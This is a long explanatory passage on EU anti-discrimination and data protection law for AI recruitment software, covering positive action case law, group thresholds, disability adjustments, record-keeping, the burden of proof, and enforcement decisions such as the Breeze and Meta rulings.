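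The finished software usually does not need anyone's ethnic origin, which again helps the vendor. But the constraint does not control how the gap closes. The software might learn to favour applicants who speak a certain language or belong to a certain club because they tend to be in group B. It might also treat group A worse. In the earlier figures, 25% of group A and 18% of group B got interviews. Cutting group A's rate to 18% would close the gap, but 560 people would lose interviews and nobody in group B would gain one.

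Weerts and colleagues warn that any method that forces equal interview rates on groups with different proportions of qualified people creates a hidden quota. Requiring the software to be equally accurate for both groups is easier to defend if the vendor does so by improving the software for group B.

Some vendors go further and give the finished software the attribute itself. This is not always harmful. If a test predicts performance well for one group but not at all for another, ignoring it for the second group may avoid mistakes. But a fixed bonus for belonging to a group is very hard to defend after Test-Achats, even if it improves the prediction. Using ethnic origin this way would also require sensitive data on every applicant for as long as the employer used the software.

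### What the Court allows as positive action

Positive action means measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected attribute. Advertising jobs to under-represented groups or offering them training rarely causes legal trouble. Favouring members of these groups when selecting candidates is much more restricted, and the Court has set most of the limits in cases about women.

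Bremen's law gave women priority over equally qualified men in sectors where women were under-represented. In the 1990s, two employees of the city's parks department, Eckhard Kalanke and Heike Glissmann, wanted the same post as section manager. The management chose Kalanke, but the staff committee objected and the post had to go to Glissmann (Brems, 1995, *Case Law*). The Court rejected this rule in *Eckhard Kalanke v Freie Hansestadt Bremen* (C-450/93, 1995), because giving women "absolute and unconditional priority" went beyond promoting equal opportunities.

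Two years later, a German teacher challenged a similar rule on promotions in *Hellmut Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (C-409/95, 1997). The rule also preferred equally qualified women, unless reasons specific to an individual man tilted the balance in his favour. The Court accepted the rule because of this saving clause, provided that the employer assessed every candidate objectively and the reasons that could favour a man did not discriminate against women. The Court recognised that equally qualified women may still have worse chances because of prejudice about their role and their working lives.

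In Badeck, the Court allowed more. The Hesse law reserved half of the training places in certain occupations for women, and set minimum shares of women for some academic posts based on their share of graduates. The Court accepted both, partly because men could train elsewhere and the academic targets reflected the number of qualified women. It also accepted an interview rule for sectors with too few women. Employers had to invite at least as many women as men, or every woman who applied, provided the women met the conditions for the job. This was acceptable because an interview does not guarantee anyone the post.

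In *Katarina Abrahamsson and Leif Anderson v Elisabet Fogelqvist* (C-407/98, 2000), the Court of Justice found that a Swedish regulation on university appointments went further than EU law allows. The regulation required universities to prefer a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex unless the difference in merit was so great that the choice would no longer be objective. The University of Gothenburg had appointed Fogelqvist to a professorship although its selection board considered Anderson better qualified. The Court ruled out automatic preference for less qualified candidates, but it would allow a preference between candidates of "substantially equivalent" merit after an individual assessment.

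An employer may therefore use a preference in selection only under these conditions:

- National law permits it. The directives allow Member States to adopt positive action but do not themselves authorise a private employer to do so.
- The group is under-represented, and the preference is proportionate to that problem.
- The candidates' qualifications are equal or nearly equal.
- Someone assesses each candidate individually and can override the preference.

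A Dutch example shows how much proportionality matters. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) describes how Eindhoven University of Technology reserved all its academic vacancies for women for a limited period from 2019. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights objected, but approved a revised scheme limited to disciplines where women held fewer than 35% of the posts.

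### Group thresholds in the running case

The quickest way to close the employer's gap would be to set a lower threshold for group B. The employer could do it without the vendor's help, because it only needs the scores. Here are six invented applicants for three interviews:

| Applicant | Group | Score | One threshold of 70 | Thresholds of 73 for A and 65 for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan | A | 78 | Interview | Interview |
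| Eva | A | 74 | Interview | Interview |
| Tom | A | 71 | Interview | Rejected |
| Sara | B | 69 | Rejected | Interview |
| Piet | A | 66 | Rejected | Rejected |
| Mina | B | 60 | Rejected | Rejected |

Both groups now have an interview rate of 50%. Sara gains an interview and Tom loses his, although he scored two points higher than she did. Piet scored above group B's threshold but still gets no interview because he belongs to group A. In the full hiring round of 10,000 people, equal rates would move 112 interviews from group A to group B. Group A would get 1,888 interviews instead of 2,000, and group B would get 472 instead of 360.

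Tom would have a strong claim. The software used his origin to assess him, the preference was automatic, and nobody checked whether Sara was about as well qualified. The employer could cite Badeck to argue that it only gave Sara a chance to compete. But it would need a national law to rely on, and its thresholds depend only on the score, whereas the Hesse rule covered only applicants who met the job's conditions.

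Weerts and colleagues outline a version that might be lawful. The employer could treat scores within a narrow band, such as five points out of a hundred, as equal and prefer the under-represented group only within that band. A recruiter would then read both applications and could still choose Tom, perhaps because he has been unemployed for two years. The width of the band must reflect how precise the scores are. If trivial changes in the wording of a CV often move its score by three points, 69 and 71 are practically the same. If the scores are very stable, the employer would struggle to explain why it treats 66 and 71 as equal.

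Even this version would require knowing Sara's and Tom's ethnic origin before the decision. The survey cannot provide that information, because it covers only some applicants and recruiters are not allowed to see the answers. A permanent scheme needs its own legal basis, such as the Dutch provision on preferential treatment for minorities.

The employer has an easier option in this example. It could hold a fourth interview, which would go to Sara on her score alone.

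### Positive action or the removal of discrimination

Few corrections that take account of group membership would be lawful if they all counted as positive action. Philipp Hacker and other scholars have compared methods that equalise results between groups to quotas. The comparison has a mathematical basis, because when groups contain different proportions of qualified people, software can equalise their results only by treating people with the same qualifications differently.

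Weerts and colleagues accept this for some methods but argue that the comparison often rests on the false assumption that the uncorrected software was neutral. If biased recruiters undervalued minority applicants, Sara's 69 may be too low, and correcting it gives her no advantage. The same is true when software reads minority applicants' CVs less accurately. Weerts and colleagues add that fear of liability may lead organisations to leave known biases in place.

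Lawyers use "positive action" in different ways, so the label alone does not show whether a correction is lawful. The European Equality Law Network's *Gender based positive action in employment in Europe* counts an employer's removal of indirect discrimination as positive action, though in a separate category from hiring preferences.

Weerts and colleagues are persuasive about better data, changed features and improved accuracy, because these make each applicant's assessment more correct. Their argument is weaker for group thresholds. Suppose an audit found that past bias had lowered group B's scores by four points on average. Some members may have lost ten points and others none, and the data don't show which. Adding four points to every group B score would leave some too low and push others too high, at Tom's expense. The employer would do better to have assessors mark the borderline applications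 again without names.

TU Eindhoven similarly considers improvements to accuracy and data quality to be clearly aimed at preventing discrimination, but finds it difficult to distinguish prevention from positive action where the software reproduces real inequality in society. An employer that wants to compensate for unequal schooling, for example, should assume that the limits on positive action apply.

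### The dating app that had to change its algorithm

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considered this boundary in its September 2023 decision on the dating app Breeze, one of the first decisions in Europe to apply equality law to an algorithm. Breeze has about 30,000 monthly users and shows each only a handful of profiles a day, so its algorithm largely determines whom they can meet. The algorithm learned from profile texts and users' likes, and had no access to photos or data on ethnicity.

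Some users complained that they saw little ethnic diversity. Breeze suspected that its algorithm was showing dark-skinned users and users of non-Dutch origin less often, because most users were light-skinned and tended to like people similar to themselves. It asked the Institute whether it could adjust the algorithm and whether raising the affected users' chances would be unlawful favouritism.

The Institute answered that Breeze was both allowed and required to prevent the disadvantage. It found indirect discrimination, for which Breeze had offered no justification. Individual users remained free to choose whom they dated, but the company was responsible for an algorithm that amplified their preferences. Correcting the algorithm would not be positive action, because it would give the affected users a more equal position rather than a privileged one.

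The decision helps vendors, but it is advisory and interprets Dutch law. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that the Institute accepted Breeze's suspicion without a statistical analysis, and that Breeze might have been able to justify its algorithm if it had tried. In February 2025 the Institute similarly held that Facebook's owner should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, which showed adverts for jobs such as receptionist mainly to women.

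Facebook's owner could measure that gap because sex is not sensitive data. Breeze had no reliable way to measure the disadvantage it had to remove, because the AI Act did not yet exist and explicit consent was the only suitable exception under the GDPR.

Article 4a(2) now covers a provider like Breeze. If other data are not enough, Breeze can ask a sample of users about their ethnic origin, compare how often the algorithm shows profiles from each group, change the algorithm and test again. The best change may not involve ethnicity. For example, recommendation software often shows popular people more than their popularity warrants, and Breeze could reduce that effect for everyone. Article 4a would not entitle Breeze to store each user's ethnic origin permanently and use it to boost their profile.

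### Why disability needs individual adjustments

Disabled people face very different barriers from one another, so an average for the whole group reveals little. Suppose 500 disabled applicants get 125 interviews, a rate of 25%, the same as everyone else. Twenty of them are blind and get no interviews because their screen readers cannot read the online test. The other 480 do slightly better than average, so the overall rate does not show the problem. A separate figure for blind applicants would help here, but many disabilities are so rare that only one or two applicants have them.

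Equality law therefore requires more than equal averages. Under Article 5 of Directive 2000/78, employers must take the measures that a particular disabled person needs to apply for a job or do it, unless this would be a disproportionate burden. Cost, the employer's size and any public funding help determine whether the burden is disproportionate. This duty of reasonable accommodation is unusual because EU law otherwise permits positive action but does not require it. Refusing a reasonable adjustment is discrimination, and other applicants cannot object that the disabled applicant got special treatment.

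The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights warns that inaccessible recruitment systems can exclude disabled people who have the skills for the job, and holds the employer responsible. For an automated interview or test, the employer should at least:

- tell applicants in advance what the test involves, and give them a person to contact about changes
- offer alternatives such as extra time, captions, typed answers or an interview with a recruiter
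- check that the software does not score things irrelevant to the job, such as a stammer, unusual eye movements or slow typing
- pay disabled people to try the system before it goes live, which can reveal barriers that no statistic would show.

The scoring also has to account for the adjustment. Suppose a test lasts 60 minutes and gives a point for every minute left over. An applicant with dyslexia gets 75 minutes and finishes in 70, but the software still counts from 60 and gives her no points for speed. The extra time let her finish but did not remove her disadvantage. Unless the job really requires speed, the vendor should switch off those points for everyone. Similarly, if a deaf applicant speaks to a recruiter instead of taking an automated interview, the ranking software may treat the missing score as zero and place him last. The employer needs a way to take such applicants out of the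 ranking and have a recruiter assess them.

A request for an adjustment may reveal health data. The employer can usually rely on the GDPR's exception for obligations under employment law, as long as it uses the information only to make the adjustment. It normally needs to know what would help, not the diagnosis. It should also keep the request out of the ranking software, which might otherwise learn to give lower rankings to people who ask for help.

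## Keeping records, proving a case and facing enforcement

Suppose the vendor has now removed the deduction for long journeys and the employer has run its test again. Each should have a file that explains what it did, because a court or regulator may ask about it after the people who ran the test have left.

### The documents and who must hold them

The GDPR already requires two of these documents. A **record of processing** lists what personal data an organisation uses, why, who receives them and when it will delete them. Small firms are partly exempt, but a firm that relies on Article 4a still needs an entry, because the article requires the firm to put its reasons in writing.

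The controller must also complete a **data protection impact assessment** before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The GDPR's examples include systematic automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with significant effects on them, which describes the employer's ranking well. The employer must explain why the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and decide how to reduce them. One assessment can cover both the ranking and the bias test, but their risks differ, because the ranking may deny people interviews while the test may leak their ethnic origin. If a high risk remains despite the safeguards, the employer must consult the data protection authority before starting the processing.

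The AI Act also requires the vendor to write **technical documentation**. It must describe the software's design and data and the measures used to check for discriminatory effects, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Vendors of recruitment software assess their own compliance, with no outside check before sale, so these reports may be the only evidence that anyone tested the software. Small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified form.

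The documentation should cover every stage of the software. Punzi and colleagues describe a typical process that extracts information from CVs, converts it into numbers, scores it and produces a shortlist for recruiters. A report on the final scores alone might not reveal that the software had failed to read foreign diplomas.

Some deployers must also carry out a **fundamental rights impact assessment** under Article 27 before they first use a high-risk system. They have to identify who may be harmed and how, describe the human oversight, and plan what to do if something goes wrong. They then report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the AI Act. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. For example, a city council that uses AI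 to rank job applicants must carry out the assessment, while a private employer using the same software is normally exempt.

The 2026 amendments let deployers reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessment or refer to them, according to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. The European Commission's AI Office must also produce a template questionnaire. Copying will not be enough if the data protection assessment covers only data leaks and not which applicants miss out on interviews.

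| Document | Who must hold it | From when | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of processing | Controllers and processors | 25 May 2018 | No fixed period |
| Data protection impact assessment | Controllers whose processing is likely to cause high risk | 25 May 2018 | No fixed period |
| Technical documentation | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for product safety components | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
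| Automatic logs of the system's operation | Providers and deployers, for the logs they control | Same dates | At least six months |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | The deployers listed in Article 27 | 2 December 2027 for the listed uses | No fixed period |

### How the burden of proof shifts

Sara, the minority applicant who scored 69 and missed the interview cutoff by one point, knows only that the employer rejected her. To prove discrimination in full, she would need the scoring formula, the other applicants' scores and their ethnic origins. Directive 2000/43 therefore requires her to establish only facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the employer must then prove that it did not discriminate. The other equality directives contain the same rule, though it does not cover criminal trials.

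The rule grew out of cases such as Danfoss (109/88, 1989). The Danish company paid individual wage supplements without explaining how it calculated them. Sand's *Proving discrimination* (2021), a set of training slides, reports that among 157 workers between 1982 and 1986, men earned 6.85% more than women in the same wage group. The Court of Justice held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. It also held that an employer could not justify paying women less by citing the quality of their work if that measure systematically favoured men. The employer must have misapplied the measure, because it was inconceivable that women's work was generally worse.

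Software that nobody can explain resembles that pay system. But the workers in Danfoss could also show the court average wages. Sara cannot calculate any group's interview rate, and 10,000 job applicants differ from one another in more ways than workers in one wage group do.

A public statement can also shift the burden of proof, as in *Centrum voor gelijkheid van kansen en voor racismebestrijding v Firma Feryn NV* (C-54/07, 2008). A director of Feryn, a Belgian garage-door installer, said publicly that the company could not employ "immigrants" as fitters because customers did not want them in their homes. Belgium's equality body sued. A labour court dismissed the claim because nobody had shown that the company had rejected an applicant over ethnic origin.

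The Court of Justice held that the statement was itself direct discrimination, since it would discourage people from applying, and that no identifiable victim was necessary. The statement was also enough to create a presumption that the company's recruitment policy discriminated. Feryn could rebut this by showing that its actual recruitment did not match the director's words. An employer who announced that its software filtered out "immigrants" would be in the same position, whatever the software actually did.

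In ACCEPT (C-81/12, 2013), a prominent shareholder in a Romanian football club said he would never accept a gay player. He had no legal power to hire for the club, but his remarks could still be used as evidence that it discriminated. The Court said the club did not have to prove it had hired gay players, because that might invade their privacy. The club could instead distance itself from the remarks and point to a recruitment policy that ensured equal treatment.

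An employer may therefore need no sensitive data to rebut a presumption based on words. A presumption based on statistics is harder to rebut without such data. To defeat a claim of indirect discrimination, the employer has to show that the figures are wrong or justify the rule that produced them, and it can't do either with a policy document.

### What a rejected applicant can find out

*CJEU*, a case summary from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), describes how Patrick Kelly, a teacher in Ireland, failed to get a place on a training course. He believed he was better qualified than the least-qualified woman offered one, and asked for information on the other candidates. In Kelly (C-104/10, 2011), the Court of Justice held that EU equality law gave him no right to that information. But the national court had to ensure that a refusal to disclose it did not undermine the rules on the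 burden of proof. EU confidentiality rules could limit any access he obtained.

The Court applied the same reasoning to recruitment in *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (C-415/10, 2012). Meister, a Russian-born engineer in her forties, applied twice to a German company looking for an experienced software developer. It rejected her both times without an interview or an explanation, and refused to tell her anything about the person it hired. The Court held that she had no right to the successful applicant's file, but that the German court could take into account that the company had refused to disclose any information and had rejected her twice without disputing that she had the advertised expertise.

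Meister still lost in Germany in 2013 because the federal labour court did not find enough evidence to presume discrimination. An employer's silence can strengthen other evidence, but an applicant is unlikely to win on silence alone.

Sara could combine several kinds of evidence. Her qualifications may match the advertisement, she can ask for her data under the GDPR, and she may find labour-market statistics on people from her minority. If the vendor lets the public try its software, a campaign group could also run matched applications through it. The employer's test results would help her more than any of these, though she may need a court order to see them.

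An employer cannot avoid an order to produce documents merely by citing other people's privacy. In Norra Stockholm Bygg (C-268/21, 2023), a Swedish dispute over a building company's staff records, the Court held that a national court must weigh the interests of everyone named in a document before ordering a party to produce it. The national court can order safeguards such as replacing names with codes.

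National law may give claimants more access to evidence. In March 2023 France's highest civil court upheld an order giving a woman the payslips of eight male colleagues, with irrelevant details blacked out. The *European equality law review* (2025) includes an article on how access to evidence of ethnic discrimination has developed in France alongside the GDPR. EU law also goes further on pay, where the Pay Transparency Directive requires that courts be able to order employers to disclose relevant evidence, even if it is confidential.

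### The right to an explanation

The GDPR gives people subject to fully automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. After SCHUFA, the case on German credit scores, Sara can argue that this right covers her ranking, even though a recruiter could have overruled it.

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. It might be enough to explain how far different data about her would have changed the result.

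A company that claims its method is a trade secret must give the disputed information to the court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

For Sara, a good explanation would be: "You scored 69. Without the deduction for your journey to work, you would have scored 79." This identifies the neutral rule she has to challenge in an indirect discrimination claim. It does not show whether the rule harms minorities more than others, so she would still need figures for each group.

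Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer of a listed high-risk system. It covers decisions that people base on the system's output as well as automated ones, so an employer could not avoid it by showing that a recruiter had read the application. The article began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it probably has little practical effect on recruitment before then.

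### Deleting the test data without losing the defence

Article 4a requires the employer to delete the ethnic data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. If Sara sues a year later, the employer can no longer repeat its analysis. Its lawyers may therefore want to keep the data, especially since the GDPR allows sensitive data to be processed when needed to defend legal claims and limits the right to erasure for the same reason.

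Those provisions are a weak basis for keeping data on 2,600 people's ethnic origins when nobody has made a claim. Article 4a makes deletion a condition of using the data, and it contains no exception for possible lawsuits. If any employer could keep the data because somebody might sue, the deadline would have very little effect.

If Sara's claim arrives before the deletion date, destroying relevant evidence could damage the employer's case, but keeping it could breach Article 4a. The employer should let only those handling the claim access the data, and promptly ask the court or data protection authority what to preserve. Under the GDPR, Sara can also ask the employer to keep her own data if she needs them for her case.

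With careful preparation, the employer can delete the individual answers and still have a good record. It can keep:

- group totals, with small groups left out
- the analysis program, the blank survey form and the rules for choosing the sample
- a copy of each version of the software, or a binding promise from the vendor to keep one
- the reasons for the correction and the results of the second test
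- the fingerprint of the data file, the access log and the deletion log.

Suppose the employer's survey produced these totals:

| | Group A invited | Group B invited | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the deduction | 520 of 2,080 (25.0%) | 94 of 520 (18.1%) | 6.9 points, plus or minus 3.8 |
| Without it | 499 of 2,080 (24.0%) | 115 of 520 (22.1%) | 1.9 points, plus or minus 4.0 |

Sara's expert can check every figure in the last column without seeing anyone's individual answer. The expert may also point out that the second result does not rule out a remaining gap of five points. But nobody can break the totals down in a new way once the data are deleted. If Sara claims that the software particularly harmed minority women over 50, the employer can answer only if it had already made a table for that group. The employer should therefore choose its tables in advance and have another analyst check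 them before it deletes the data.

These totals can also hurt the employer. The first row is strong evidence for anyone the old software rejected, including Sara, and correcting the software does not cancel their claims. It would be short-sighted for a cautious lawyer to advise against all testing for this reason, because claimants can use other statistics and the employer would have nothing to answer them with.

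Ordinary application data raise a similar timing problem, because the employer needs them to explain a particular rejection. In Germany, an applicant normally has two months from the rejection to make a written claim and then three months to sue. The employer can justify keeping applications until such periods end, but not indefinitely.

### The Facebook job advertisement cases

Two equality bodies applied these rules to Facebook in 2025. The campaign organisation Global Witness had placed adverts for real jobs in several countries, including France and the Netherlands, between 2022 and 2023. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men made up 90.9% of those who saw adverts for stereotypically male jobs such as mechanic, while women made up 78.6% of those who saw adverts for jobs such as preschool teacher.

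The test needed no access to Facebook's code or its users' data. It was also fairly robust, because a surplus of men among Facebook's users might explain the first figure, which skews towards men, but not the second, which skews towards women.

Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Facebook's owner, Meta, accepted that gender could be one of the algorithm's inputs. It also said it did not let advertisers target job adverts by gender, but the complaint concerned how the algorithm delivered adverts after the advertiser had placed them.

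On 18 February 2025 the Institute found that the tests created a presumption of indirect discrimination and that Meta had failed to rebut it, according to the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. The Institute reasoned that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it, and had not shown that it did so. A company that had measured the effect and tried to reduce it would at least have had evidence to offer.

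France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar result on 10 October 2025. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that the body found indirect sex discrimination because the system treated users differently according to their gender. That reasoning is close to the definition of direct discrimination, which Meta could not have justified, but both bodies classed the discrimination as indirect. According to Reuters, the French body recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory and gave it three months to report on its measures. Meta rejected the decision and said it was assessing its options.

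Neither decision forced Meta to change anything, because the Dutch opinion was advisory and the French body could only make recommendations. Courts can make binding rulings. In the Deliveroo case, the company failed to explain how its ranking worked, and the Bologna court held this against it. The court awarded €50,000 to the trade unions that had sued, although no individual rider was a claimant. In the DUO case, the Dutch state accepted liability.

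### Who enforces the rules

**Data protection authorities** enforce the GDPR. They can inspect the employer's records, order it to stop a test or delete data, and impose fines. They do not decide discrimination claims, although unlawful data use and discrimination often occur together.

**Market surveillance authorities** enforce most of the AI Act. They can demand documents, order corrections and take a system off the market. Anyone who believes a company has breached the Act can complain to them, but the Act does not entitle that person to compensation.

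Under the amended Article 75, the **AI Office** alone supervises most AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI systems that form part of very large online platforms. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes placing targeted job adverts, so the AI Office could eventually examine the kind of algorithm that the Dutch and French bodies criticised. It can enter business premises, copy records, make companies' promises legally binding and order them to preserve data.

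**Equality bodies** help people who have suffered discrimination. Directives 2024/1499 and 2024/1500, which Member States had to write into national law by 19 June 2026, set minimum standards for their independence, resources and powers. Equality bodies must be able to investigate, obtain information, issue opinions or decisions, and take part in court proceedings. Each country may choose whether these bodies sue in their own name, on a victim's behalf or in support of a victim, so a case like Feryn is still easier to bring in some countries than in others.

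Article 77 of the AI Act helps equality bodies obtain evidence that Sara cannot get herself. They may request any documentation that a company keeps under the Act if they need it for their work. Before the 2026 amendments, they could ask the company directly. Now they ask the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer where necessary and without undue delay. This gives companies a single contact, but it may slow an investigation if the authority is short of staff. If the documents are not enough to establish whether a system discriminates, the equality body can ask for a technical test of the system.

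**National courts** decide individual claims. They can award compensation and, depending on national law, order an employer to stop using a ranking.

### Fines and compensation

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using a practice banned by Article 5 of the AI Act | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaching a provider's or deployer's main high-risk duties | €15 million or 3% |
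| Giving an authority incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Using sensitive data without an exception, or denying people their GDPR rights | €20 million or 4% |
| Failing to keep a record of processing or do a required impact assessment under the GDPR | €10 million or 2% |

The maximum fine is normally the higher figure. For small and medium-sized firms, the AI Act uses the lower one, and the 2026 amendments extended this to slightly larger companies (small mid-caps), except for breaches of Article 5. The GDPR has no such rule. A small vendor with a turnover of €20 million therefore risks a fine of at most €600,000 for breaching its main duties for high-risk systems, but in theory up to €20 million for mishandling the data in its bias test. Actual fines must be proportionate and are usually far below the maximum.

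An employer that ignores the conditions of Article 4a loses the exception, so its test becomes unlawful processing of sensitive data under the GDPR. Member States set the penalty that a national authority can impose on a deployer for skipping its fundamental rights assessment. No fixed EU maximum applies, because Article 99(4) of the AI Act does not list that duty. The AI Office, by contrast, can fine the companies it supervises for breaching any applicable provision, and can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until they cooperate.

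The EU equality directives set no common scale of fines. They require penalties to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and leave the rest to national law. In Germany, for example, an applicant who would not have got the job anyway can receive at most three months' salary for non-financial harm. One such award would be a minor expense for a large employer, but hundreds of claims based on the same ranking might add up to a substantial sum.

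### What the later deadlines change

The 2026 amendments delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months, to December 2027, for recruitment and other listed uses, and by a year, to August 2028, for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union gave the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real because they postpone rules she considers too demanding without fixing them.

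The delay also affects rejected applicants. Vendors need not produce the technical documentation until December 2027, so an equality body that uses Article 77 before then may find little to request. This gap will last longer for software already on the market by that date, because most of it is exempt. Sara would still have the GDPR's right to an explanation and would still benefit from the shift in the burden of proof, regardless of when the vendor sold the software.

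The employer may have to defend the ranking in court long before the vendor has to document it, so it should use its contract to obtain what the Act does not yet require: a list of the features that affect scores, the vendor's test results, notice of every change, copies of old versions, and help answering applicants and courts. If the vendor refuses, the employer may be unable to explain its own decisions to a judge and should consider buying different software.
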